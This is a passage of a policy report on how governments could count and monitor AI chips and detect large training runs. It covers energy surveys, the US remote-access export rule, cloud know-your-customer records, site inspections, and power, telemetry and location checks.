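On November 27, EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872. It would cover data centers designed for at least 1 megawatt of IT power, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, averaging 8.7 hours each. That total of 12,200 hours is more than twice what the Commerce Department expected for its abandoned reports on training runs and clusters, but is spread over far more companies. At EIA's hourly rate, each response would cost a little over $800.

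EIA told Warren in April that it planned a mandatory survey, but it didn't say in its November notice whether companies will have to answer, and it didn't list the questions. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots. The public can comment on the notice until January 26, 2027.

The survey will also be slow. In 2027 EIA would collect data for 2026, a year in which the world's stock of AI computing power may have more than doubled. Annual consumption suits energy statistics, but a count on the last day of the year would be much more useful for measuring computing power, because a chip installed in December uses almost no electricity that year.

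### What utilities could report

Governments can collect some of the same information from utilities instead of data centers. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would direct EIA to measure data centers' electricity use. Grist reported that the bill was still before the Senate, but 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that Congress passed it on December 1. According to the same report, the act requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, an existing survey of utilities.

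The report also describes a proposal, approved by the federal energy regulator, that requires utilities in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, to enter customers that use 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads. The register would include steelworks as well as data centers, but large sites can't easily stay off it because utilities have to supply their power. EIA could therefore use it to identify large data centers that had failed to return the form.

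A bill in the House of Representatives would come closer to producing a list of AI sites. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes its requirement for annual environmental reports from facilities above 50 megawatts that house equipment for training or running AI models. The Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports, except for confidential business information. The reports would cover environmental effects, but each filing would also show that the facility held AI hardware, which neither the EU's database nor a register of large loads can show. The bill has been in committee since June and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

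### The Texas audit

Texas has had a much higher response rate than the EU. On the governor's orders, the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions about energy, water, tax breaks and effects on neighbors to the developers of over 400 data center projects. According to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026), developers responded for 95 percent of the projects. They may have done so partly because they need ERCOT's cooperation to connect to the grid, and partly because ERCOT had promised to publish only combined results.

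Developers were much less willing when ERCOT later asked for permission to publish their individual answers, and by December 3 only six projects had indicated that they were open to it. ERCOT thought developers might be worried about revealing exact locations, so it now plans to ask for the county instead of GPS coordinates. That would do little to hide a large site, since Epoch AI found Amazon's data centers in Mississippi after learning only which county they were in.

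ERCOT plans to finish the audit by December 10 and to release the volunteers' answers in January, but the state won't list the projects that refused. Six volunteers out of 400 can't represent the rest, so outsiders will have to rely on the combined report. Texas officials will know far more, at least about power, but the topics KEDT mentions don't include the number or type of chips.

### Malaysia's plan to count GPUs

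Malaysia has a more direct interest in chips, because US officials suspect that smugglers send them through the country to China. On November 12, 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced plans for a law that would make data centers disclose their operators, their locations and the number of GPUs they import, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026) adds that data centers would have to report their electricity use, and that the government has approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 are operating.

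The government knows much more about data centers' power supply than about their chips. The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026) reports that the government had approved 12.3 gigawatts for data centers by August, but expects their peak demand to reach only 8.39 gigawatts by 2030. Johari said that operators must now pay for capacity they reserve and don't use. This should discourage them from reserving power years early, making reservations a better guide to what they will build.

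The larger gap is in information about customers. In a later written reply, Johari said that the ministry did not yet have details of the data centers' customers in China. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes an analyst, Royce Tan, who considers this understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and most have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators only rent out space and power to companies that bring their own servers, so they may not know who uses the chips.

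Johari also narrowed the plan so that data centers will have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls. That is enough to help Washington enforce its rules, but it would leave Huawei's chips out of the count, and might leave out Google's TPUs if the law uses the word "GPU" literally. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027.

An import count wouldn't catch the scheme that Johari described, in which companies rented space in a Malaysian data center, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. Their import declarations could have been perfectly accurate. The government would also need to know how many chips are still there:

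Chips on site = chips at last count + arrivals − departures − chips scrapped

If operators reported all of these every year, an inspector could visit a site and compare the reports with the chips in the racks. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites Tom's Hardware as noting that the minister didn't say whether there would be inspections or whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers.

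Tom's Hardware also called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone. Power data can't give an exact count, but it can show that a declared number is far off. CoreWeave's figures from 2024 imply about 1.4 kilowatts of capacity per chip, so 10,000 similar chips would need roughly 14 megawatts. If a site that declared 10,000 chips never drew more than 5 megawatts, most of them would have to be idle or somewhere else. If only 500 were missing, the difference would be about 0.7 megawatts, which normal changes in workload could easily hide.

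### National totals from China, the OECD and the Federal Reserve

China's government publishes totals for computing power, but they are hard to compare with anyone else's. In an action plan of October 2023, the industry ministry and five other agencies set a target of more than 300 exaFLOP per second by 2025 (one exaFLOP is 10^18 FLOP). "Intelligent" computing, meaning AI chips, was to make up 35 percent, or 105 exaFLOP per second. The rest would come from ordinary servers and supercomputers, so treating the total as AI computing power would overstate it almost threefold.

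The number format matters even more. A capacity of 105 exaFLOP per second is equivalent to about 106,000 H100s at the chip's 16-bit speed, but nearly 1.6 million at its standard 32-bit speed of 67 trillion operations per second. If a national total doesn't specify the format, a reader who guesses wrong could misjudge the equivalent number of chips by a factor of 15. A total for capacity inside China also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

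The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has tried using the public websites of large cloud providers to record which countries have cloud regions (groups of data centers) that rent out AI chips. The method, which it proposed in 2025, requires no confidential information from companies, and anyone can repeat it for dozens of countries with little effort. But it measures only whether AI chips are available in a country, not how many there are. A region with a thousand chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand, and clusters that companies keep for themselves aren't counted. The results can help a government decide whether its researchers have to rely on foreign data centers, but not whether the country could train a frontier model.

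Official statistics are so sparse that even the Federal Reserve has used a nonprofit's figures. De Soyres and colleagues there took computing capacity by region from Epoch AI's old supercomputer dataset for their February 2026 note on trade in AI hardware. They disclosed that the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total and called the Chinese figures a lower bound. The figures below are in exaFLOP per second, apparently at 16-bit precision.

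| Region | December 2024 | July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 919 | 1,401 | +52% |
| China | 349 | 359 | +3% |
| European Union | 51 | 85 | +67% |
| Rest of the world | 169 | 197 | +17% |

China's capacity grew more than fivefold during 2024, so growth is unlikely to have almost stopped in 2025. Epoch AI probably could no longer verify new Chinese systems. A reader who missed the warning might conclude that export controls had halted Chinese construction.

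The label "lower bound" can also mislead, because it applies to the amount of Chinese computing power and not to China's share. That share is 18 percent in the July figures, well above the 10 percent that Epoch AI later estimated from customs records. The old dataset missed Chinese systems, but it also missed most of Google's chips and many other American ones.

The note's figures for planned clusters have a different bias. They show US capacity more than tripling during 2026, while chip sales suggest that the world's stock would only slightly more than double. Companies like to announce new clusters, some of which will be late. The Federal Reserve's economists could have done little better with public data, because no US agency had counted the chips.

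### Questions to add to an energy survey

EIA could start to fill this gap by adding a few questions to Form EIA-872. The most valuable question would be how many AI chips of each model were installed at the site on December 31. Both the number and the model are needed, as Epoch AI's revision for Huawei's site in Wuhu showed. Operators should be able to answer easily, because they need to know what is in their racks to power and cool it. EIA would have to publish a list of the models to include, or each operator would decide for itself which processors are AI chips.

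The form should also ask who owns the chips. A company that rents out only space and power may not know the chip models, but it knows its tenants, and EIA could ask those tenants instead. Knowing the owner would also let EIA remove duplicates when a landlord and a tenant both report the same servers.

The survey would be more useful for safety policy if it also asked how many of the chips share a network fast enough to work on a single training run, and which customer uses the most chips. The first question is needed because the size of a site's largest cluster can't be worked out from its total number of chips. Some owners would strongly resist the second, and a first survey could omit it and still produce a good national count.

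EIA can reasonably argue that chip counts fall within its remit, because its notice covers "energy-related physical and operational characteristics" and the type of chip largely determines how much power a server needs. The 1-megawatt threshold is also low enough to cover sites built for large training runs, since a 1-megawatt site with equipment like Aiken's would need about three and a half years for a 10^26 FLOP run in 8-bit arithmetic, or seven years in 16-bit.

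The survey answers would do little directly to help enforce export controls, because the law protecting them lets EIA publish only combined figures. But a national total would show how far off estimates based on chip sales are for the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. If the survey found 20 percent fewer chips than sales imply, analysts would have reason to look for unsold stock, unreported sites or exports they had missed.

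## Records held by chip exporters and cloud companies

Chip sellers and cloud companies already keep many of the facts that an energy survey has to collect from more than a thousand data centers, some of which have never compiled them. Sellers need an address to deliver an order, and cloud companies need to know how many chips a customer used before they can send a bill.

A government also needs records from only a few companies. Five hyperscalers own about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, about 94 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centers in Johor, Malaysia. Two companies, DayOne and Bridge Data Centres, run all three. Epoch AI doesn't know of every site, but these two companies' customer records could still show who their tenants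 are, which satellite images can't.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can't legally buy the most advanced US chips without a license, but for years they could rent them in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that such rentals now provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and about a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models.

On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" into force. As an interim final rule, it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual remark as a sign that the government was divided over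 issuing it.

Under the rule, a seller needs a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center outside the United States if the seller knows that the site gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and companies anywhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. A Chinese group therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

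A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100's 8-bit speed is 1,979, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. Its 16-bit speed is half as high, but the multiplier is twice as large, so the result is the same. This avoids the confusion over number formats that affects other thresholds. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 758 H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s, to exceed 12 million TPP.

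The threshold, equivalent to 758 H100s, is very small by the standards of AI safety rules. At 40 percent of their rated speed, that many chips would need more than five years to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 8-bit arithmetic. They would draw about 1.1 megawatts at CoreWeave's ratio of power to chips. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, Chinese customers would cross the threshold by renting less than 1 percent of the chips. The rule's wording appears to count all such customers together, although Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each customer group.

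Separate sites count as one if their networks let them share work "as a unified whole". Renting 400 H100s at each of two linked data centers would therefore exceed the limit.

To show that it doesn't know of a restricted use, a seller must get information about the data center's know-your-customer checks, which establish who its customers are and who owns them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a restricted use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The rule also covers indirect customers, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes include companies outside China that use the chips to train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one.

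A data center that takes on such customers after the chips arrive needs BIS's permission. Data centers that already serve them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The rule refers to data centers that provide a "significant volume" of computing power. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that BIS doesn't define this phrase, but suggests that it probably includes anything over 12 million TPP.

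The rule also requires sellers to get a license for any shipment of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or for a transfer within those countries, regardless of who will use the chips. No license is needed if the recipient has US headquarters or a US parent, but the seller must report each shipment to BIS by the first business day of the following month. Nvidia servers for a Microsoft data center in Malaysia, for example, need a monthly report instead of a license. According to National Law Review (2026), the report must include the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

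### What information the rule creates

The licensing rule creates records that would be useful even if BIS approved every application, although BIS can reduce Chinese access to chips only by refusing licenses or punishing violations.

| Record | Who produces it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| License application | Seller, or a data center with restricted customers | BIS |
| Monthly report on exempt shipments to the five countries | Seller | BIS |
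| Checks on customers and their owners | Data center | Data center and seller; BIS on request |
| Chip-hours and bills | Cloud company | Cloud company |

The largest gain is in the five countries. Starting in November 2026, license applications and monthly reports together should cover nearly all legal shipments of advanced US chips to them. If Malaysia passes its planned law on GPU imports, the US and Malaysian governments could compare their records for each chip model, which would be much more informative than comparing customs totals for servers.

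BIS would still have a record only of new arrivals, with no count of the chips that were already there. A license shows how many chips a company is allowed to ship, but the company may ship fewer. A monthly report doesn't show where the chips are a year later, and the required fields don't include serial numbers, which Gigabyte used to trace the rack found in Shanghai.

BIS will learn much less about sales elsewhere. If a seller ships 50,000 chips to a German data center with no Chinese customers, the rule requires neither a license nor a monthly report. The seller should have records of the data center's customer checks, but BIS will see them only if it asks. The rule therefore can't give BIS a worldwide total. The public will see little of what BIS receives, because US export law generally keeps licensing information confidential.

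BIS demands more in its January 2026 rule on sales of certain chips to China, which requires applicants to list remote users from China and several other countries. Because the names are in the application, BIS doesn't have to guess which seller's files to request.

The November rule also requires foundries to check where a chip designer and its ultimate parent are based, and to get licenses to ship many advanced chips for designers that lack US approval. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. ChinaTalk expects the foundries' checks to reveal how much Chinese designers had relied on a system in which manufacturers certified the chips themselves.

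BIS may also learn about older deals. It maintains that a 2023 rule already required a license if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data center, with more than half of the computing power, and it urges companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Nvidia seems to have been preparing for this. Earlier in November, it told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. But BIS will probably hear about only some of these deals, because Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls its reading of the old rule contestable, and Katten recommends that companies consult a lawyer before disclosing anything.

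### Two plans that the government abandoned

The Biden administration wanted a much broader view of where chips go. In January 2025, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), which would have required licenses for exports of advanced chips to every country, with exceptions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes caps on how much computing power many countries could import. To apply the caps, BIS would have had to keep a running total of each country's imports.

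The exceptions to the license requirement would also have produced information. A company could have received chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. According to JD Supra, exporters would have had to notify BIS in advance of some shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, around 200 H100s. Large cloud companies could have obtained a general authorization to build data centers around the world, but they would have had to report to BIS and keep at least 75 percent of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

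The AI Diffusion Rule would have come much closer to creating a register of exported chips than the November rule does. But it would have required restricting sales to friendly countries in order to count them, and industry and allied governments protested. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally rescinds it.

The other plan would have collected information without restricting sales. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep details such as their addresses, payment methods and the IP addresses they log in from. Resellers abroad would have had to do the same. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report the run within 15 days, including its planned dates and an estimate of the number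 of computing operations.

The department took comments until April 2024 but doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. The identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, but the reports on training were based on Executive Order 14110, which he revoked in January 2025. A future government would therefore need a new legal basis for the training reports, which matter most for AI policy.

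The proposal would have filled an obvious gap in the current rules. The November rule applies only to chips outside the United States, so a Chinese company can rent any number of chips inside the country, and its cloud provider has no general duty to tell the government. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

### What cloud companies could record and check

Researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar checks in 2023, before either government plan. They adapted the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. Cloud companies would identify customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power, keep records on them and report high-risk cases to the government. A provider can also cut off a customer at once, whereas a government can't recall chips already sold.

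Heim and colleagues went further in a 2024 paper that treated cloud companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Besides keeping records, these companies could protect models from theft, check developers' claims about their training runs against their computing bills, and refuse service to developers that break the rules.

Billing records can rule out a large training run more reliably than they can prove one. Even at full 8-bit speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 14 million H100-hours, so a customer that bought 5 million can't have completed one with that provider. At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, the run takes 35 million hours. But a customer that bought 35 million may have used them all to answer users' questions, or left many of the chips idle, since customers often pay for reserved capacity even when they don't use it.

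A bill that lists the customer's name, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours would let a regulator rule out most customers and question the few others. The bill doesn't show what the customer used the chips for, and a provider that rents out whole machines may not see what software runs on them.

This is a problem for the November rule because it has an exception that depends on how the chips are used. A seller needs no license if the data center's restricted customers use the chips only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users. The seller must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the seller made. DayOne, which operates the two largest sites in Johor, earns 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. ByteDance recommends videos on TikTok and also develops AI models, and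 it can do both on the same chips. BIS would need access to usage logs, or someone it trusts inside the data center, to confirm that a cluster only ranks videos.

### Ways around the records

A Chinese developer can set up a company in another country under someone else's name. BIS expects data centers to look for "direct or indirect ownership or control", partly because it worries about restructurings and spinoffs. That covers more than the location of the parent company's headquarters, but a check based on documents the customer supplies won't expose a well-run front company. Payment sources, the identity of the engineers who log in, and tax records would be harder to fake, but a cloud company doesn't have the tax records.

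The US government has been slow to require ownership checks more generally. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended its restrictions on listed companies to any business they own by half or more. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) concludes that exporters couldn't comply without tracing foreign customers to their ultimate owners. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that rule until November 9, 2026, and PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists a notice extending the suspension. Exporters still have to investigate owners for large data center deals, but the suspension gives them less reason to build a system that covers all their customers.

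A data center may lease a cluster to a small cloud company, which sells the computing time to a broker, which sells it to the final user. The data center's records then name only the small cloud company. Investigators suspect that Megaspeed was an intermediary of this kind. Katten recommends that contracts prohibit resale to restricted companies and allow audits, which at least gives the data center a right to ask who the later buyers are.

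A developer can stay below a threshold that each provider applies alone by splitting work among several providers. If it buys 12 million H100-hours from each of three cloud companies, each purchase is below the 14 million that a 10^26 FLOP run needs with chips at full speed, but the total of 36 million is enough even at 40 percent of full speed. Spreading one pre-training run over unconnected clouds would be slow, but pre-training a model on one cloud and using another for reinforcement learning is much easier. A regulator could detect split purchases only if the providers identified customers in the same way, for example by the registration number of the ultimate parent, and sent their totals to one office.

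When a developer trains on its own chips, as Google, Meta and xAI do on a very large scale, no cloud company has records of the training. Suppliers can report how many chips these developers bought, except for those Google designs itself. Unlike a cloud provider's bills, the developers' internal logs are not independent evidence. A government therefore needs to require these companies to report to it directly.

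Data centers that rent out only space and power have no billing data for individual users. Even before the November rule, Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warned that these hosts could be liable for what their tenants and subtenants do. It advised hosts to know which GPUs they house, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose.

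### Whether BIS can use what it collects

ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects the November rule to add about a hundred license applications a year. That estimate may be too low, because Malaysia alone has approved 117 data center projects. US companies' projects are exempt, but a single project may need several licenses.

Even a hundred license applications could cause delays, because BIS has become much slower at processing them in recent years. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. BIS could still have learned from the applications how many chips each company wanted and where. The public learned of them only when the House of Representatives disclosed them on the day the rule took effect.

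Verifying applications is also harder than reading them. BIS needs people to visit data centers and compare the machines with the paperwork, but for years it had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to researchers at CNAS. It relies heavily on foreign governments. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department could impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. That may encourage cooperation, but it doesn't provide Malaysia or Thailand with inspectors who can tell a working server from a dummy.

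ChinaTalk also doubts that the administration wants to enforce the rule, because a week after BIS released it, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang. In ChinaTalk's model, for every additional 10 percent of China's rented computing power that the rule stops, China's most advanced computing capacity is delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. About half of the spread in the model's results comes from uncertainty about how much rented computing power the rule will stop.

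BIS could do more with its current staff if it put the monthly reports into a common electronic format and checked them automatically against licenses and customs filings. Officers could then concentrate on the cases that don't match.

### Cost, privacy and lost customers

Holland & Knight expects a "significant new compliance burden" throughout the chip and AI industries. For large rentals, the checks would cost little relative to the rental price. A customer with 758 H100s pays roughly $10 to $20 million a year at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, so even a $50,000 investigation of its ownership would add at most half a percent to that bill. The burden is a bigger concern for a cloud company with thousands of small customers. If all restricted customers count toward one total, the company has to screen everyone to be sure the total is below the limit. BIS could fix this by exempting very small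 rentals.

Customers also worry about confidentiality, which many data centers have promised them. Ownership checks and chip-hours don't reveal anyone's code or data, which addresses part of this concern. But the November rule makes data centers give customer information to the companies that sell them chips, some of which have interests in the same market. Nvidia, for example, has invested in CoreWeave, so CoreWeave's rivals have good reason not to show Nvidia their customer lists. Data centers could send the lists directly to BIS, or an independent auditor could check them and give the seller only the result.

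US cloud companies have long warned that such rules will drive foreign customers to competitors abroad. This was a reasonable complaint about the 2024 proposal, which would have applied to US providers and their resellers but not to a foreign company with the same Nvidia chips. The November rule instead applies to whichever company has the chips, so a customer can't avoid it by moving from Amazon to a provider in Singapore. A customer could switch to a cloud that uses Huawei's chips, but Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia. The rule is also meant to make cloud companies lose some business. Even before BIS released it, Oracle had cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns.

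Companies may also challenge BIS's authority in court. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to its export rules, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale sees this as a reason to doubt that BIS already has all the authority it now claims.

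The sellers' duties are probably safer in court than the data centers', because they concern shipping a physical product, which BIS clearly can regulate. If a court struck down only the data centers' duties, Nvidia and the server makers would still have to ask before each delivery who the data center's customers were. But the data center could take on a Chinese customer the following month without telling anyone.

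## Tests of technical checks on chips and data centers

Export licenses and customer checks rely on what companies declare. In the Supermicro case, smugglers allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers to support a false declaration. To check a declaration, a government needs evidence beyond the company's own statements. The options below start with the least intrusive.

| Check | What the government sees | What it can confirm | State in December 2026 |
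|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | The building and a sample of its chips, on one day | How many chips are there, and which models | Usable now |
| Power meter for the whole facility | Power draw, at least twice a second | Whether a large training run is under way | Tested in simulation |
| Summary data from chips | Each chip's power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings | Whether the chips are training a model | Tested on up to eight chips at once |
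| Location verification | Each chip's identity and rough position | Whether a chip is near its declared site | Nvidia software covers over 100,000 chips |
| Functions built into every chip | A protected count of operations, or control over whether the chip runs | The size of a training run | Needs research and development |

The checks are ordered by how much access to the equipment each one needs. Location verification has to work on every chip it covers, but it reveals less about a company's business than readings of power and memory use do.

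### Inspecting a random sample

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors could start at once if governments let them in. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors don't have to look at everything, and they couldn't, because visits take a lot of labor and BIS has long been short of officers in Southeast Asia.

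If a share *f* of the declared chips is missing and an inspector checks *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose a data center's operator declares 10,000 chips but has sold 500 of them. The site's power use would hardly reveal the difference. An inspector who picks 60 entries at random from the inventory and asks to see those chips has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. A sample of 60 would also be enough at a site with 100,000 chips and 5,000 missing, because the result depends on the share that is missing. If only 1 percent were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300.

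The inspector has to choose the sample of chips to check, and can't rely on stickers to identify them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically, so an inspector could check each chip in the sample this way.

A government can choose the sites at random too. If inspectors visited 11 of Malaysia's 55 operating data centers a year and checked 60 chips at each, they would check only 660 chips a year. An operator with 5 percent of its chips missing would have a 19 percent chance of being caught in a given year (a 20 percent chance of a visit times a 95 percent chance that the sample reveals a missing chip) and a 47 percent chance over three years.

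Whether a 19 percent chance of detection deters an operator depends on the penalty. If the operator made an assumed $5,000 on each of the 500 chips, it would gain $2.5 million, and cheating would lose money on average once the penalty exceeded about $13 million. Losing access to new Nvidia chips would cost a real cloud company much more than that.

Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that shell companies disappear once the chips are on their way to China. Inspectors who made a random visit the following year would find an empty office, and the shell company would lose almost nothing. Inspectors should therefore visit new buyers within weeks of a delivery, and visit large sites more often than small ones.

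Random inspection also works only for sites on the list, so a government needs sales records and satellite images to find the others. A 19 percent chance per year would be far too low for a treaty on training runs, because a large hidden cluster could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in days.

### A power meter for the whole facility

Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange results and repeat, so their power draw rises and falls with each round, about once a second. Chips that answer users' requests have no such shared rhythm.

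In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to find this rhythm in the power draw of an entire facility. The government could clamp its own meter onto an input cable, so it wouldn't have to trust the operator's chips or software.

The rhythm is hard to detect because it drifts, for example when chips overheat or network links slow down. A simple test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of simulated training runs with a steady rhythm but only 23 percent of those whose rhythm drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. It splits a five-minute recording into short overlapping pieces and looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one piece to the next. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, this method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised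 runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With one reading a second, it detected only a third. The annual totals that energy agencies collect can't be used to detect the rhythm.

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is still too high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from a whole day, which produced only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites.

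Operators can make detection harder. The most effective concealment in the study hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the day-long test still caught 87 percent of those runs. A longer test would have caught almost none of the rest. In small experiments, concealment also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 percent. At the lower figure, a $100 million run would cost $193 million, which would deter most companies but perhaps not a government with a secret program.

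All the detection rates come from simulated data. The simulation of training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference and haven't compared it with real recordings. They measured the loss of efficiency on a language model with 30 million parameters, more than 10,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1-405B. Nobody has yet tested the method on a real cluster with an outside meter, so it isn't known how much of the signal gets through the power equipment between the cluster and the meter.

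Real data centers may also produce more false alarms, because some inference work and the power management of some chips have regular cycles. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. There is now an estimate, but it holds only for sites that resemble the simulated ones.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would not measure the size of a training run. A site allowed to train small models would also trigger it, so the detector is most useful where the operator has declared that it does no large-scale training.

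### Readings from the chips themselves

Nvidia's chips already measure their own power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether such readings reveal AI training. They recorded nine of these measurements once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the chip or expose the customer's code, data or model.

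The researchers made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. They disguised the activity in almost half of the training runs. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories. It classified 98.2 percent of 30-second stretches correctly and misclassified 3.06 percent of the other work as training.

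That error rate matters a great deal if hidden training is rare. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 clusters and ten of them are secretly training models. The classifier would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 30 of the other 990, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. Longer observation would remove random errors, but an innocent program that resembles training could still be flagged every time. A flag would therefore justify questioning the operator, but it would be poor grounds for a fine.

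In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier. Against the hardest disguises, designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent if the classifier hadn't been trained on that type. After training on examples, it detected them all. A regulator would have to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

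The classifier did better when training was spread over several chips, detecting at least 99.6 percent of disguised runs of types it hadn't seen. That is encouraging, because large training runs always use many chips. But the largest test used eight chips, and OpenAI used more than 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra.

The readings are also only as trustworthy as the software that reports them. A cloud company can monitor the chips a customer rents because the customer doesn't control the underlying machine. A company that trains on its own chips could falsify the data unless the hardware prevented it. Regulators could therefore use this method first with cloud companies, which could add the results to their billing records.

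It wouldn't answer every question about how chips are used. Evidence of training on ByteDance's rented chips, for example, wouldn't show whether the company was training a chatbot or a recommender system, and BIS's remote-access rule exempts recommender systems.

However, regulators don't need to identify everything that chips do. Over 90 days, 10,000 H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the checks confirm that 15 million of them went to inference, 6.6 million remain. A 10^26 FLOP training run needs at least 14 million, so the operator can't have completed one there in that time.

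### Location from the speed of a signal

Smugglers move chips between visits. Location verification is meant to reveal this by measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

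Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a chip in Johor, Malaysia, answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds round trip, it is at most 200 kilometers away, or 300 if the signal traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, would take at least 38 milliseconds through fiber and 25 even in a vacuum, so the chip can't be there.

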